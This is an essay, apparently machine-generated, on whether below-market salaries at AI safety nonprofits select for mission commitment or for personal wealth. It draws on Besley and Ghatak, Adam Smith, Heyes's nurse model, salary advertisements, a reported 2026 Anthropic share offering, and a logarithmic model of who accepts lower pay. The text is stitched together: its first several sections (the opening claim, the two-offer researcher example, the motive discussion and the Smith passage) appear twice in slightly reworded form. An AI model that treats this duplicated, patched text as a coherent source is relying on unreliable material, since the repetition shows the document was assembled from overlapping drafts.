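# Does Lower Pay at AI Safety Organizations Select for Commitment or for Wealth?

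## The claim that lower pay selects for commitment

AI safety organizations are nonprofits and government institutes that try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They hire from the same small pool of researchers and engineers as the companies that build those systems, and they usually pay less. Some people who run or fund these organizations see the gap as an unfortunate result of tight budgets. Others defend it, arguing that lower salaries put off candidates who mainly want money and leave the ones who care about the mission. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, and the charity incubator AIM have both had policies of paying below market. Critics respond that low salaries mostly put off people who cannot live on them.

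Suppose an AI company offers a machine learning researcher $500,000 a year in salary and shares, a safety nonprofit offers $200,000, and the researcher takes the nonprofit job. The nonprofit's director would like to read this as mission commitment, meaning that the researcher values the organization's goal for its own sake, enough to give up $300,000 a year for it and to make decisions that serve it when nobody is checking.

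But the researcher may simply have other money. Shares from an earlier company job, a partner with a good salary or parents who paid for the flat would all make the missing $300,000 much easier to do without. It's also possible that neither explanation is right. The company's offer may be weaker than it looks, for example because the contract lasts only a year or the shares can't be sold. The researcher may love this particular research problem and be willing to work on it for anyone who allowed it. People with no dependents and low expenses can take a pay cut without much thought, and so can people who expect two years at a respected nonprofit to lead to a bigger company offer.

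These reasons for accepting lower pay all look the same to a director, because each leads to a signed contract. Many people are also both well off and devoted to a cause, and having money makes it easier for them to act on that devotion.

### Why an employer would care about motive

Safety organizations have more reason than most employers to care why someone took the job, because their managers can measure very little of the work. Some staff test new AI models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks; the UK's AI Security Institute does this inside government. Others study what goes on inside a trained network, design ways to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors, or write policy proposals. If a tester spends three months looking for a flaw in a model and finds none, the model may be sound or the tester may not have looked very hard. A researcher who is free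 to choose questions can pick ones that bear on the danger or ones that will make a nice paper, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models an employer who cannot observe effort and can only pay a bonus if a project succeeds. In the model, a worker's effort equals the bonus plus the value the worker personally places on success, so an employer with motivated staff can get the same effort for a smaller bonus. Besley and Ghatak describe their approach as "selection rather than incentives", meaning that an employer who finds people who already share the organization's goals has less need to motivate them with pay.

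Bonuses can also do harm when only part of the work is measurable. In *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, a lecture on two decades of this research, Ghatak (2026) explains the standard argument that rewarding the measurable task can draw effort away from the other one. For example, an evaluator paid per completed test may complete more tests but neglect work that is harder to measure. Ghatak also describes a "mission integrity problem", which seems to fit safety work well. The socially better action is only sometimes worth its drawbacks, and only the person on the spot can tell when. An outsider who sees the action can't tell whether it was right. Whether to delay a report for another month of testing is a decision of this type.

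Funders have the same trouble with the organizations they fund. Johnston and Johnston (2020) point out in *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* that a donor cannot easily verify that a charity delivered what it promised, and that the legal bar on nonprofits distributing their earnings to owners gives the donor some reassurance. That rule removes one temptation, but it does not make a researcher careful.

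Wanting committed staff is reasonable, but the 2005 model does not show that low pay will identify them. Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can fully observe which workers are motivated and by what. They also assume that workers have no wealth, so the model cannot address the critics' concern that low pay selects for wealth. In his lecture, Ghatak does describe mission-oriented employers attracting motivated workers with lower wages, but again under full information. He lists the case where employers can observe neither ability nor motivation as an open problem, and calls screening for both "tricky". These results therefore apply to an employer who already knows who is committed and can hire those people for less, not to a director who hopes to find out who is committed by offering less.

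People are also committed to a particular mission. Motivated workers in the model get less out of a project whose mission differs even slightly from their own. In AI safety, one person may want to work closely with AI companies and another may want to stop them. Both might take a large pay cut, but each might be a poor hire for the other's employer. Besley and Ghatak also warn that staff matched closely on mission can come to resist change.

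### What the missing pay buys

The idea that people accept less money for better work goes back at least to Adam Smith. In *Inequalities Arising from the Nature of the Employments Themselves*, a part of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith observed that a blacksmith seldom earned as much in twelve hours as a coal miner did in eight, because the smith's work was cleaner and safer and took place in daylight. Economists now call this a compensating differential, meaning the part of a pay difference that offsets how pleasant, unpleasant or meaningful a job is. Smith also counted honor as part of the reward. He wrote that honorable professions paid too little, all things considered, and that the public executioner was paid very well for the amount of work involved.

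Smith's chapter has a parallel for each explanation of the researcher's choice. Hunting and fishing paid badly because so many people enjoyed them, which matches the explanation that researchers love the work. Parents or relations often had to support an apprentice through the years of training, which matches the explanation that researchers have money behind them. Young men enlisted as soldiers for less than a laborer's wage because they imagined distinctions that mostly never came, and Smith thought the same overconfidence drew people into the law, where perhaps one student in twenty would make a living. Smith also thought that goldsmiths, physicians and lawyers earned more partly because other people had to trust them, and that their pay had to give them a standing to match. If safety research is a position of trust, this is a reason to pay researchers more.

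A compensating differential shows up in an individual's decision through the reservation wage, the lowest salary at which that person would take a particular job. Our researcher might take the nonprofit post for anything above $180,000 but refuse the company for less than $450,000. When the researcher accepts $200,000, the director learns only that the reservation wage was no higher than that, not why it was so low. A person needs more commitment to accept if their outside offer (the best pay they could get elsewhere) is higher, and less if they have more income besides the salary. Two people with the same reservation wage can therefore have very different amounts of commitment, and I doubt that any negotiation over salary alone would reveal the difference.

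## The claim that lower pay selects for commitment

AI safety organizations are nonprofits and government institutes that try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They hire from the same small pool of researchers and engineers as the companies that build those systems, and they usually pay less. Some people who run or fund them see the gap as an unfortunate result of tight budgets. Others defend it, arguing that a lower salary puts off candidates who mainly want money and leaves the ones who care about the mission. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, and the charity incubator AIM have both paid below market as a matter of policy. Critics answer that a low salary mostly puts off people who cannot live on it.

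Suppose a machine learning researcher turns down $500,000 a year in salary and shares at an AI company to take a $200,000 job at a safety nonprofit in the same city. The nonprofit's director would like to see this as mission commitment, meaning that the researcher values the organization's goal for its own sake, enough to give up $300,000 a year for it and to make decisions that serve it when nobody checks.

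But the researcher may have other money to rely on. Shares from an earlier company job, a partner with a good salary or parents who paid for the flat would all make it much easier to give up the $300,000. It is also possible that neither commitment nor wealth explains the choice. The company's offer may be weaker than it looks, for example because the contract lasts only a year or the shares can't be sold yet. The researcher may love this particular research problem and be willing to work on it for anyone who allowed it. People with no dependents and low expenses can take a pay cut more easily, and so can people who expect two years at a respected nonprofit to lead to a bigger company offer.

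All of these look the same to a director because they all end in a signed contract. They also overlap, since many people are both well off and devoted to a cause, and having money makes it easier to act on that devotion.

### Why an employer would care about motive

AI safety organizations have more reason than most employers to ask why someone took the job, because their managers can measure very little of the work. Some staff test new AI models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, as the UK's AI Security Institute does inside government. Others study what goes on inside trained networks, design ways to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors, or write policy proposals. If a tester spends three months looking for a flaw in a model and finds none, the model may be sound, or the tester may not have looked very hard. A researcher who is free to choose questions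 can pick ones that bear on the danger or ones that will make a nice paper, and an outsider may struggle to tell which the researcher did.

Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) models an employer who cannot observe effort and can only pay a bonus if a project succeeds. In the model, a worker's effort equals the bonus plus the value the worker personally places on success, so an employer with motivated staff can get the same effort for a smaller bonus. Besley and Ghatak describe their approach as "selection rather than incentives", meaning that an employer who finds people who already want what the organization wants has less need to motivate them with a bonus.

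Bonuses can also do damage when only part of the work is measurable. *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents* (Ghatak 2026), a lecture on two decades of this research, reviews the standard argument that rewarding the measurable task can draw effort away from the other one. For example, an evaluator who earns a bonus for each completed test may complete more tests but put less effort into work that is harder to measure. The lecture also describes a "mission integrity problem", which seems to fit safety work rather well. The socially better action is only sometimes worth its cost, and only the person on the spot can see when it is. An outsider who observes the action still cannot tell whether it was right. Whether a worrying test result justifies another month of expensive testing is a decision of this type.

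Funders have the same problem with the organizations they support. *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (Johnston and Johnston, 2020) points out that a donor cannot easily verify that a charity delivered what it promised, and that the legal bar on nonprofits distributing their earnings to owners gives the donor some reassurance. The bar removes one temptation to underdeliver, but it does not prevent careless research.

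It is reasonable to want committed staff, but the 2005 model does not show that low pay will find them. Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can see which workers are motivated, and by what. They also assume that workers have no wealth, so the model cannot test the critics' concern that low pay selects for wealth. Ghatak's lecture does describe mission-oriented employers attracting motivated workers with lower wages, but again under full information. Where employers can observe neither ability nor motivation, he treats the problem as open and says only that screening "may be tricky". These results apply to an employer who already knows who is committed and can hire those people for less, not to a director who hopes to find out by offering less.

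Commitment is also specific to a mission. In the model, motivated workers get less out of a project whose mission doesn't quite match their own. Two devoted doctors, for example, can disagree about how to treat a patient. In AI safety, one person may want to work closely with the companies and another may want to stop them. Both might take a large pay cut, and each might be a poor hire for the other's employer.

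### What the missing pay buys

The idea that people accept less money for better work is at least as old as Adam Smith. In *Inequalities Arising from the Nature of the Employments Themselves*, a part of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith observed that a blacksmith seldom earned as much in twelve hours as a coal miner did in eight, because the smith's work was less dirty, less dangerous and done in daylight. Economists now use the term "compensating differential" for the part of a pay difference that offsets how pleasant, unpleasant or meaningful a job is. Smith also counted honor as part of the reward. He thought that honorable professions paid too little, all things considered, while the public executioner was paid very well for the amount of work he did.

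Smith's chapter contains versions of most of the explanations for the researcher's choice. Hunting and fishing paid badly because so many people enjoyed them, just as researchers may accept less because they love research. Parents or relations often had to support an apprentice through the years of training, which matches the explanation that the researcher has other money to live on. Young volunteers enlisted as soldiers for less than a laborer's wage because they imagined distinctions that never came, and a similar overconfidence drew people into the law, where Smith put the odds of making a living at one in twenty or worse. Another of Smith's arguments counts against low pay for safety work. Goldsmiths, physicians and lawyers earned more partly because other people had to trust them, and Smith thought their pay had to give them a social standing that matched that trust. If safety research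 is a position of trust, this argument favors a higher salary.

In an individual decision, the compensating differential appears in the reservation wage, the lowest salary at which a person would take a given job. It depends on both the person and the job. The researcher with two offers might take the nonprofit post for anything above $180,000 and refuse the company for less than $450,000. Accepting the nonprofit post at $200,000 shows that the researcher's reservation wage for it is no higher than that, but not why it is so low. The commitment a person needs to accept a job rises with their outside offer (the best pay they could get elsewhere) and falls with their other income (the money they can live on besides the salary). Two people with the same reservation wage can therefore differ greatly in commitment.

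Economists call it a labor donation when a worker knowingly accepts lower pay because they value what the employer does. Preston (1989), in *The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World*, modeled white-collar workers who accept less than the market wage for the chance to benefit society. *The Moral High Ground* (2007), a study of how the directors of Canadian nonprofits see their own pay, describes the forgone wages as something the worker regards as a gift to a cause, with volunteers as the extreme case. It also discusses an argument by the economists Femida Handy and Eliakim Katz that lower wages lead suitable people to select themselves, which is an earlier academic version of the claim safety organizations now make.

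Both "knowingly" and "because" matter in that definition. If the researcher could never have earned $500,000, there was not much to donate. *Compensation in the Nonprofit Sector* (Ruhm and Borkoski, 2000) makes this point about whole sectors: a gap between nonprofit and company wages may be a compensating differential, or the two kinds of employer may just have workers who differ in ways that the usual wage comparisons miss. The paper also mentions people who care a lot about working conditions and not much about money, and who would take a pleasant low-paid job anywhere. The "ideologues," a term the paper borrows from the economist Susan Rose-Ackerman, are closer to true donors. They accept nonprofit pay because they want to be surer that their effort serves the cause and does not just enrich shareholders. A safety researcher could turn down an AI company for the same reason.

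Even real donors do not always produce a pay gap. *Nonprofit Wages* (Hirsch, Macpherson and Preston, 2017) explains that the wage depends on the marginal worker, the last person employers need to fill their jobs. If there are forty safety jobs and sixty qualified people who would happily work for $200,000, employers can fill every job at that salary. If only twenty such people exist, employers have to pay the market rate to attract twenty others. If everyone in the same job gets the same salary, the devoted twenty get the market rate too, so their pay no longer reflects their commitment. An organization can thus pay market salaries to a staff full of people who would have worked for less.

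Researchers who study government work have tried to measure the motive directly. Wright and Grant (2010), in *Unanswered Questions about Public Service Motivation*, quote the standard definition of public service motivation, which the public administration scholars James Perry and Lois Wise gave in 1990, as a "predisposition to respond to motives grounded primarily or uniquely in public institutions". Put simply, it is a wish to serve the public, and QIC-WD's *Public Service Motivation*, a summary for practitioners, notes that people can act on it in nonprofits as well as in government. Perry and Wise counted three sorts of motive: feelings for other people, a sense of duty, and more self-regarding attractions such as the excitement of making policy, which is similar to love of the work. A high score on a measure of public service motivation is some evidence of mission commitment at a safety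 organization, but the two differ, partly because a person with a strong wish to serve the public may have no view on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### Selection and crowding-out

Suppose the nonprofit raises its salaries from $200,000 to $350,000, and a year later its research seems less careful. A defender of low pay might say that the new salary changed what sort of person applies, accepts or stays, which would be a selection effect. Alternatively, the same people may have changed their behavior. Staff who used to chase an odd result over a weekend because it bothered them may have begun to see their work as a paid service, and to stop when they had done what their contract requires. Economists and psychologists call this motivational crowding-out. Ghatak contrasts it with the usual assumption in economics that pay adds to a person's existing motivation. Besley and Ghatak leave it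 out of their model and treat each worker's motivation as fixed.

Selection and crowding-out call for different responses, though people often confuse them because both imply that higher pay leads to less devotion. A director can counter a selection effect by interviewing more carefully or asking applicants for evidence of past work on the problem. Interviews don't prevent crowding-out, because it affects people who already work there and were sincere when they joined. Evidence for one effect is also not evidence for the other. If a bonus makes existing workers less helpful in an experiment, a director learns very little from that about who would answer a job advertisement with a higher salary. Much of the argument about crowding-out also concerns payments tied to particular actions rather than higher flat salaries.

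A workplace can also change people's values, which can look like selection. Wright and Grant stress that a survey of current employees cannot distinguish organizations that attract, choose and keep motivated people from organizations that make people more motivated after they join. If the staff of a low-paying safety nonprofit turn out to be unusually devoted, the salary may have drawn devoted people, or several years among colleagues who talk about AI risk may have made them devoted. Finding out would require measuring commitment before people choose their jobs and again later.

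### Applying, accepting and staying

Even with selection defined this way, "lower pay selects for commitment" can be a claim about those who apply, those who accept an offer or those who stay, and it could be true of one group and false of another.

Some people decide not to apply for a job when they see a low salary in the advertisement. Some of them care mostly about money, as defenders of low pay hope, but others have parents to support. Still others may be as committed as anyone on the staff. Morduch and Szafarz (2019), in *Altruism and Occupational Choice*, consider a worker who wants to do good and has to choose between direct work at a nonprofit and a better-paid company job that would allow larger donations. If that worker chooses the company, they have turned down low pay out of commitment.

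It also matters whether a director cares about the share of committed applicants or the number. Suppose thirty people apply at $200,000, twenty of them committed, and a hundred apply at $350,000, forty of them committed. The lower salary attracts a higher share of committed applicants, two thirds against two fifths, but the higher salary attracts twice as many. Other things equal, a director who can recognize commitment in an interview should prefer the second pool, and one who would in effect be picking at random should prefer the first. The case for low pay as a filter is therefore strongest when the employer has no other reliable way to screen applicants.

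Employers make offers only to candidates they have already selected. If they selected well, these candidates are all committed, and a low salary can only sort them by something other than commitment. Strong candidates tend to have strong outside offers, so the finalists who decline may well be the more able or less wealthy ones. The example of the researcher with two offers, which seemed so convincing, also concerns this stage.

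People decide every year whether to stay, and their circumstances change even if their commitment doesn't. After four years at the nonprofit, the researcher is better known and the company's offer has grown. The researcher may now have a child or higher rent, and the savings that made $200,000 bearable may be gone. A colleague who owns company shares gets the same outside offers but can afford to decline them. Someone who joined to build a résumé leaves about when they had planned to. Without changing its salaries, an organization could attract committed people at twenty-five and, ten years later, have kept mostly the ones with money.

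## Measuring how much less a safety organization pays

The pay gap has a salary part and a shares part, and at the best-funded safety nonprofits the salary part has almost disappeared. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement for safety researchers in San Francisco, offers $350,000 to $500,000 a year plus shares. METR, a nonprofit in nearby Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers $286,000 to $503,000 in its 2026 advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. Someone who picks METR over Anthropic may still give up a lot of money, but most of it will be shares, which are much harder to value than a salary.

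### Advertised salaries

Job advertisements are the most useful public evidence, partly because California requires employers with fifteen or more staff to include a salary range. The ranges for OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* and Transluce's *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* are both close to Anthropic's. Transluce is a San Francisco nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

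Governments and universities pay far less. The UK's AI Security Institute advertised research posts in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance for scarce technical skills. Many US universities pay new postdoctoral researchers according to a scale from the National Institutes of Health, which started at about $62,000 in 2025.

| Employer | Role | Place | Annual salary | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
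| Anthropic | Alignment researcher or engineer | San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Alignment researcher | San Francisco | $295,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| METR | Technical staff, evaluations | Berkeley | $286,000–$503,000 | No |
| Transluce | Research scientist or engineer | San Francisco | $250,000–$500,000 | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Researcher | London | £65,000–£145,000 | No |
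| US university | First-year postdoctoral researcher | National scale | About $62,000 | No |

METR's *Careers* promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs," which looks accurate. At the bottom of the range METR pays 18 percent less than Anthropic, and at the top it pays slightly more. But each range covers several levels of seniority, and an outsider can't tell whether two employers would put the same person at the same point, so the only reliable comparison is between two offers to the same candidate. Someone at the bottom of a METR range may be fairly senior, since METR's (2026) advertisement for an infrastructure engineer required at least eight years of experience and offered $285,548 to $428,581. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) ties the required experience to an internal job level that it does not state.

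Pay also varies a lot among safety nonprofits. Another one in San Francisco has advertised for a research engineer at $140,000 to $200,000. The advertisement is undated, but if that range still holds, an engineer at the top of it could earn at least $86,000 more at METR, which is also a Bay Area nonprofit.

### Choosing the comparator

A $200,000 salary can be a large cut or a large raise, depending on what the person would otherwise earn. A researcher who could start at Anthropic on $350,000 gives up 43 percent of that salary, not counting any shares. A first-year postdoctoral researcher more than triples their income, and a program manager earning $90,000 at an ordinary charity more than doubles theirs. Someone at the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale, which was capped at $195,200 in 2025, gets a slight raise.

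Other employers of AI researchers fall in between. Datology AI, a startup that works on training data for AI models, has offered research scientists $180,000 to $300,000 plus shares. Moving from there to a $200,000 job could mean a $100,000 cut or a $20,000 raise. Biohub, a biology research nonprofit, has advertised $150,000 to $350,000 or more for AI researchers, so they can earn well above a typical charity salary even at an employer that is neither an AI company nor a safety organization.

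The comparison also has to be between salaries for the same job. OpenAI has offered $380,000 to $500,000 to researchers who work on the safety of AI agents, and $162,000 to $240,000 to a program manager on alignment. A nonprofit that paid everyone $200,000 would pay its researchers about half the company salary or less, and its program managers roughly the full company salary. If program managers were easier to hire, the director couldn't tell from that which group cares more about the mission.

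The right salary to compare against depends on the purpose of the comparison. A director who wants to know what one employee gave up needs that person's own outside offer, preferably in writing. Their previous salary is a poor substitute, because a postdoctoral researcher on $62,000 may have a company offer of $350,000. A funder checking whether a budget is extravagant would learn more from what other nonprofits pay for the same role. A director setting the salary for a new post needs to know what the likely finalists could earn elsewhere, including those who would turn the job down. California employers cannot legally ask applicants about their past pay, but they can ask what salary an applicant expects.

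### What the shares are worth

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 gave employees a market price for shares they could previously value only roughly. The company sold the shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026) described a combined windfall of $232 billion for about 5,300 employees.

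That figure is easy to misread. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) traces it to 1.77 billion shares under options, which let employees buy at a fixed price, and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which turn into shares if the employee stays long enough. At $83 each, they average $43.9 million per employee. EconoTimes notes that the prospectus does not show how the awards are spread among employees, that employees had not yet worked long enough to earn the stock units, and that the calculation ignores tax.

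The $43.9 million is irrelevant to a candidate who gets an offer from Anthropic now. Employees pay an average of only $2.91 a share to exercise those options, because the company granted many of them when it was worth far less. New employees usually receive shares valued at around the current price, so they get the grant's current value and gain more only if the price rises.

The past rise matters much more to an employee who is thinking of leaving, because departing employees normally forfeit unvested shares. Gülen (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic offered to buy employees' shares at a company valuation of about $350 billion. By the end of the first day of trading the valuation was five times as high, although each share gained less than that if the company issued new ones in between. A researcher who joined in February may therefore lose far more by moving to a nonprofit than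 a new candidate loses by turning Anthropic down, even if the nonprofit offers both the same salary. Employees keep vested shares when they leave, so those shares count as other income and not as part of the gap.

Company accounts don't show what a new employee would get either. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reported an average compensation cost of $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. That is more than twice the highest salary in the alignment advertisement, so it presumably includes shares. It also averages over people who joined at very different times.

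Even shares that trade on a stock exchange are worth less to an employee than the same amount in cash. The employee has to wait for them, can't spread the risk in the meantime, and depends on the same company for a salary. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that the share price was down to $88.30 by the close of Anthropic's second day of trading. It also calculated that the number of shares available to trade would more than double within 76 days, as agreements barring earlier holders from selling expire, and warned that this could push the price down. Investors could read the same schedule in the prospectus, though, so the price may already reflect it. Shares in an unlisted company warrant a larger discount, because employees can often sell only when the company arranges or permits it.

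### Two offers after tax

Suppose the $500,000 company offer consists of a $350,000 salary and a $600,000 grant of stock units that vests over four years, or $150,000 a year at today's share price. The nonprofit offers $200,000 and no shares. The researcher is single, lives in San Francisco and has no unusual deductions. At 2026 rates, federal and state taxes would take roughly 34 percent of the nonprofit salary and 39 percent of the company salary. They would take about 49 percent of the shares, because stock units are taxed as wages when they vest, at the rates that apply to income above the salary.

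The value of the shares needs two adjustments before tax. If the first installment arrives after a year, the researcher might assume a 10 percent chance of leaving before then and receiving no shares, which reduces the first year's $150,000 to $135,000. The researcher might then take off another 30 percent for the risk of holding so much in one company. The 30 percent is a judgment, and someone with large savings could reasonably choose a smaller discount.

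| First year | Company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $350,000 | $200,000 |
| Salary after tax | $213,000 | $132,000 |
| Shares at today's price | $150,000 | $0 |
| Shares after both discounts | $94,500 | $0 |
| Discounted shares after tax | $48,000 | $0 |
| Total after tax | $261,000 | $132,000 |

The researcher gives up about $129,000 a year in spendable money, which is much less than the $300,000 difference between the two headline offers but still about half of what the company offer is worth. The loss would be $81,000 if the shares became worthless and around $230,000 if their price doubled before they vested.

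Now suppose the nonprofit offers $350,000, which is well within METR's range. The salaries are then equal, and the gap falls to $48,000, the after-tax value of the discounted shares. Benefits could narrow it further. METR matches employees' retirement contributions up to 8 percent of salary, though a careful comparison would also count whatever the company contributes. Both nonprofits pay less than the company, but a director at the second has much less reason to treat accepting its offer as evidence of sacrifice.

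### Where comparisons go wrong

People who want to show how much safety researchers give up tend to compare them with the best-paid people in the industry. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after one year, having joined on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, but very few people at safety nonprofits could have had an offer like that. The job board that carried Anthropic's June 2026 advertisement also published a median salary of $300,000 for research engineers, based on 89 advertised salaries between $125,840 and $500,000. That median excludes shares and covers only one job board, but it is probably closer to what an ordinary candidate could expect than the top of Anthropic's range is.

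Location can distort the measured pay gap just as badly. OpenAI's alignment researchers may work in San Francisco or London, and the company says base pay varies with the local market. Someone deciding whether to join the UK's AI Security Institute in London should compare its salary with a London offer from OpenAI. Comparing £145,000, converted to dollars, with a San Francisco salary would count differences in rent, tax and health insurance as a sacrifice for the mission.

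Pay figures also go out of date quickly. An older METR advertisement offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000, and an earlier version of Anthropic's alignment advertisement offered $315,000 to $340,000. Comparing METR's old range with Anthropic's current one would give a gap of $192,000 between the minimum salaries, three times the gap between the minimums in the newer ranges.

Tax filings have this problem too, and a more serious one. US nonprofits disclose some salaries on Form 990, their public annual tax return. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a program that trains safety researchers, collected them from 2019 to 2023 for many organizations that work on AI safety or belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Kidd concluded that their employees were highly paid, with 2023 salaries clustering around $178,000. Organizations of similar size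 often paid different amounts for equivalent roles, which Kidd tentatively attributed to differences in funding.

The filings leave out most ordinary staff. A nonprofit has to list its officers, directors and key employees, but beyond those only the five highest-paid people earning more than $100,000. Kidd argued that the missing lower salaries made little difference to the yearly medians, because the data seemed to follow a standard statistical curve. That may address the $100,000 cutoff, but it doesn't address the limit of five. At a nonprofit with eight employees the list may include nearly everyone, while at one with eighty it includes only the people at the top. An organization that grew from eight employees to eighty could therefore appear to pay more without having raised the salary for any job.

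Kidd's data also include a large grantmaker, and grantmakers often pay more than the organizations they fund. A director could use the filings to check what a nonprofit paid its leaders in a given year, but would need to ask the nonprofit what it now offers a new researcher.

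## Working out who will accept a lower salary

The researcher with two offers would earn about $261,000 a year after tax at the company and $132,000 at the nonprofit. A small model can show how commitment to the mission and other income together determine whether the researcher accepts the nonprofit's offer. In the model, low pay can select the same staff for both commitment, as its defenders claim, and wealth, as its critics claim.

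### The commitment threshold

Call the outside offer W, the nonprofit's salary w and the person's other income y, all in dollars a year after tax. Other income is the same in either job. Suppose the person values total income by its natural logarithm, written ln, which means that losing half of it is equally bad at every level. A drop from $300,000 to $150,000 hurts exactly as much as a drop from $100,000 to $50,000. Mission commitment, m, is an extra benefit in the same units, which the person gets only from the nonprofit job. The person accepts the nonprofit's offer when

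ln(w + y) + m ≥ ln(W + y)

Moving the first term to the right-hand side gives

m ≥ ln((W + y) / (w + y))

The right-hand side is the commitment threshold, the lowest level of mission commitment at which a person with that outside offer and that other income accepts the salary.

A person with commitment m would give up at most a share 1 − e^(−m) of their total income to work at the nonprofit. The share is 10 percent if m is 0.1, 39 percent if m is 0.5, and 63 percent if m is 1. If the researcher with two offers has no other income, they need a commitment of at least 0.68 to take the $200,000 salary, or at least 0.20 if the nonprofit pays $350,000.

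The threshold falls as other income rises because the same number of dollars becomes a smaller part of what the person lives on. Someone with no other income who chooses a $150,000 nonprofit salary over $300,000 at a company gives up half their income. If a partner earns another $150,000, household income falls from $450,000 to $300,000, a loss of a third. With $1.35 million a year from investments instead, the loss is 9 percent. The slope of the threshold with respect to y is 1/(W + y) − 1/(w + y), which is negative whenever the company pays more than the nonprofit. An employer who wanted everyone to face the same threshold would have to pay people with other income less.

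Unavoidable expenses count as negative other income. A parent who spends $50,000 a year on childcare in either job is left with $250,000 or $100,000, so the threshold rises from 0.69 to 0.92.

### A thousand researchers

Now suppose 1,000 qualified researchers each have an outside offer of $300,000. Their commitment is spread evenly from 0 to 1. One in five has other income of $150,000 a year, the rest have none, and the two groups are equally committed on average. The nonprofit would hire any of them and has to decide what salary to offer.

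| Nonprofit salary | Accept, no other income | Accept, with other income | Number accepting | Their average commitment | Share with other income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 0.50 | 20% |
| $225,000 | 71% | 82% | 733 | 0.63 | 22% |
| $150,000 | 31% | 59% | 364 | 0.80 | 33% |
| $125,000 | 12% | 51% | 201 | 0.84 | 50% |
| $110,000 | 0% | 45% | 90 | 0.77 | 100% |

At a salary of $150,000, people without other income accept if their commitment is at least 0.69, and people with other income accept if it is at least 0.41. The 364 people who accept are much more committed than the pool they came from, with an average of 0.80 compared with 0.50, but a third of them have other income, compared with a fifth of the pool. A defender of low pay can therefore cite the higher commitment of this group, while a critic can cite its larger share of people with other income.

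The director learns less about commitment when a better-off person accepts the lower salary. People with other income who accept can have a commitment anywhere from 0.41 to 1, averaging 0.70. Those without other income who accept must have a commitment above 0.69, averaging 0.85.

The effect of a pay cut depends on how far the salary is cut. Going from $300,000 to $225,000 raises average commitment by 0.13 and barely changes the share of better-off people. Going from $125,000 to $110,000 lowers average commitment, because the last people without other income drop out, and they were among the most committed in the pool. Of the 200 researchers with a commitment above 0.8, all would accept $150,000, 140 would accept $125,000 and 40 would accept $110,000.

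### When the outside offer doubles

If AI companies raise their offers to $600,000 and the nonprofit keeps paying $150,000, the threshold for people without other income rises to 1.39. None of them accept, because nobody in the population has a commitment above 1. The threshold for people with other income rises to 0.92, and 8 percent of them accept.

The nonprofit now has 17 willing candidates, with an average commitment of 0.96. Another 67 people without other income are just as committed, but all of them turned the job down. The nonprofit would have to pay more than about $221,000 to attract even the most committed of them. A director who met only the 17 willing candidates would probably conclude that the low salary was working very well.

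In this example, the nonprofit's salary selected for both commitment and wealth until another employer raised its pay. After that, the same salary excluded everyone without other income, though the nonprofit had not changed its policy. This can also happen within one organization that pays everybody $150,000, if its junior staff could earn $300,000 elsewhere and its senior staff could earn $600,000.

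Besley and Ghatak also found that higher productivity in the profit-seeking sector eventually forces mission-oriented employers to pay more, even to people who share the mission. In their model, when a worker's outside option is good enough to matter, the bonus equals what the outside market requires minus the worker's motivation. The effect of outside productivity disappears if the profit-seeking sector has unemployment, because the worker's alternative is then no job. AI researchers with several company offers clearly have outside options good enough to matter.

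### Nurses and the wrong sort of applicant

The best-known formal argument that low pay selects for commitment is about nurses. *The Economics of Vocation* (Heyes 2003, published 2005) divides potential nurses into those with a vocation and those without. Nurses with a vocation give better care than any contract could enforce, and they get a benefit worth v from the work itself. People without a vocation apply if the wage w is higher than r, the pay they could get elsewhere, while people with one apply if w + v is higher than r, so they will accept a lower wage.

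Suppose half of potential nurses have a vocation, which they value at $10,000 a year, and outside pay is equally likely to be anything from zero to $50,000. At a wage of $10,000, 40 percent of people with a vocation and 20 percent of the others apply, so two thirds of applicants have a vocation. At $30,000, 80 and 60 percent apply, so the number of applicants with a vocation doubles but their share falls to 57 percent. Heyes proves that a higher wage lowers the share for a broad class of distributions of outside pay. He accepts that a health service can pay more to get more nurses, and argues only that doing so has a hidden drawback.

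In *Why a well-paid nurse is a better nurse* (2006), the economists Julie Nelson and Nancy Folbre objected, among other things, that some caring nurses need a well-paid job to support their families. Critics make the same argument about AI safety salaries, but Heyes's model can't account for it. A nurse's other income, y, is added to both sides of the comparison between w + v and r, so it cancels out. A nurse with a rich family therefore makes the same choice as a nurse with the same v and r who has three children to support. This happens because Heyes treats every dollar as equally valuable, however many the person already has. If the value of money is logarithmic instead, an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. Other income then doesn't cancel out, and a lower salary no longer always leads to a more committed staff.

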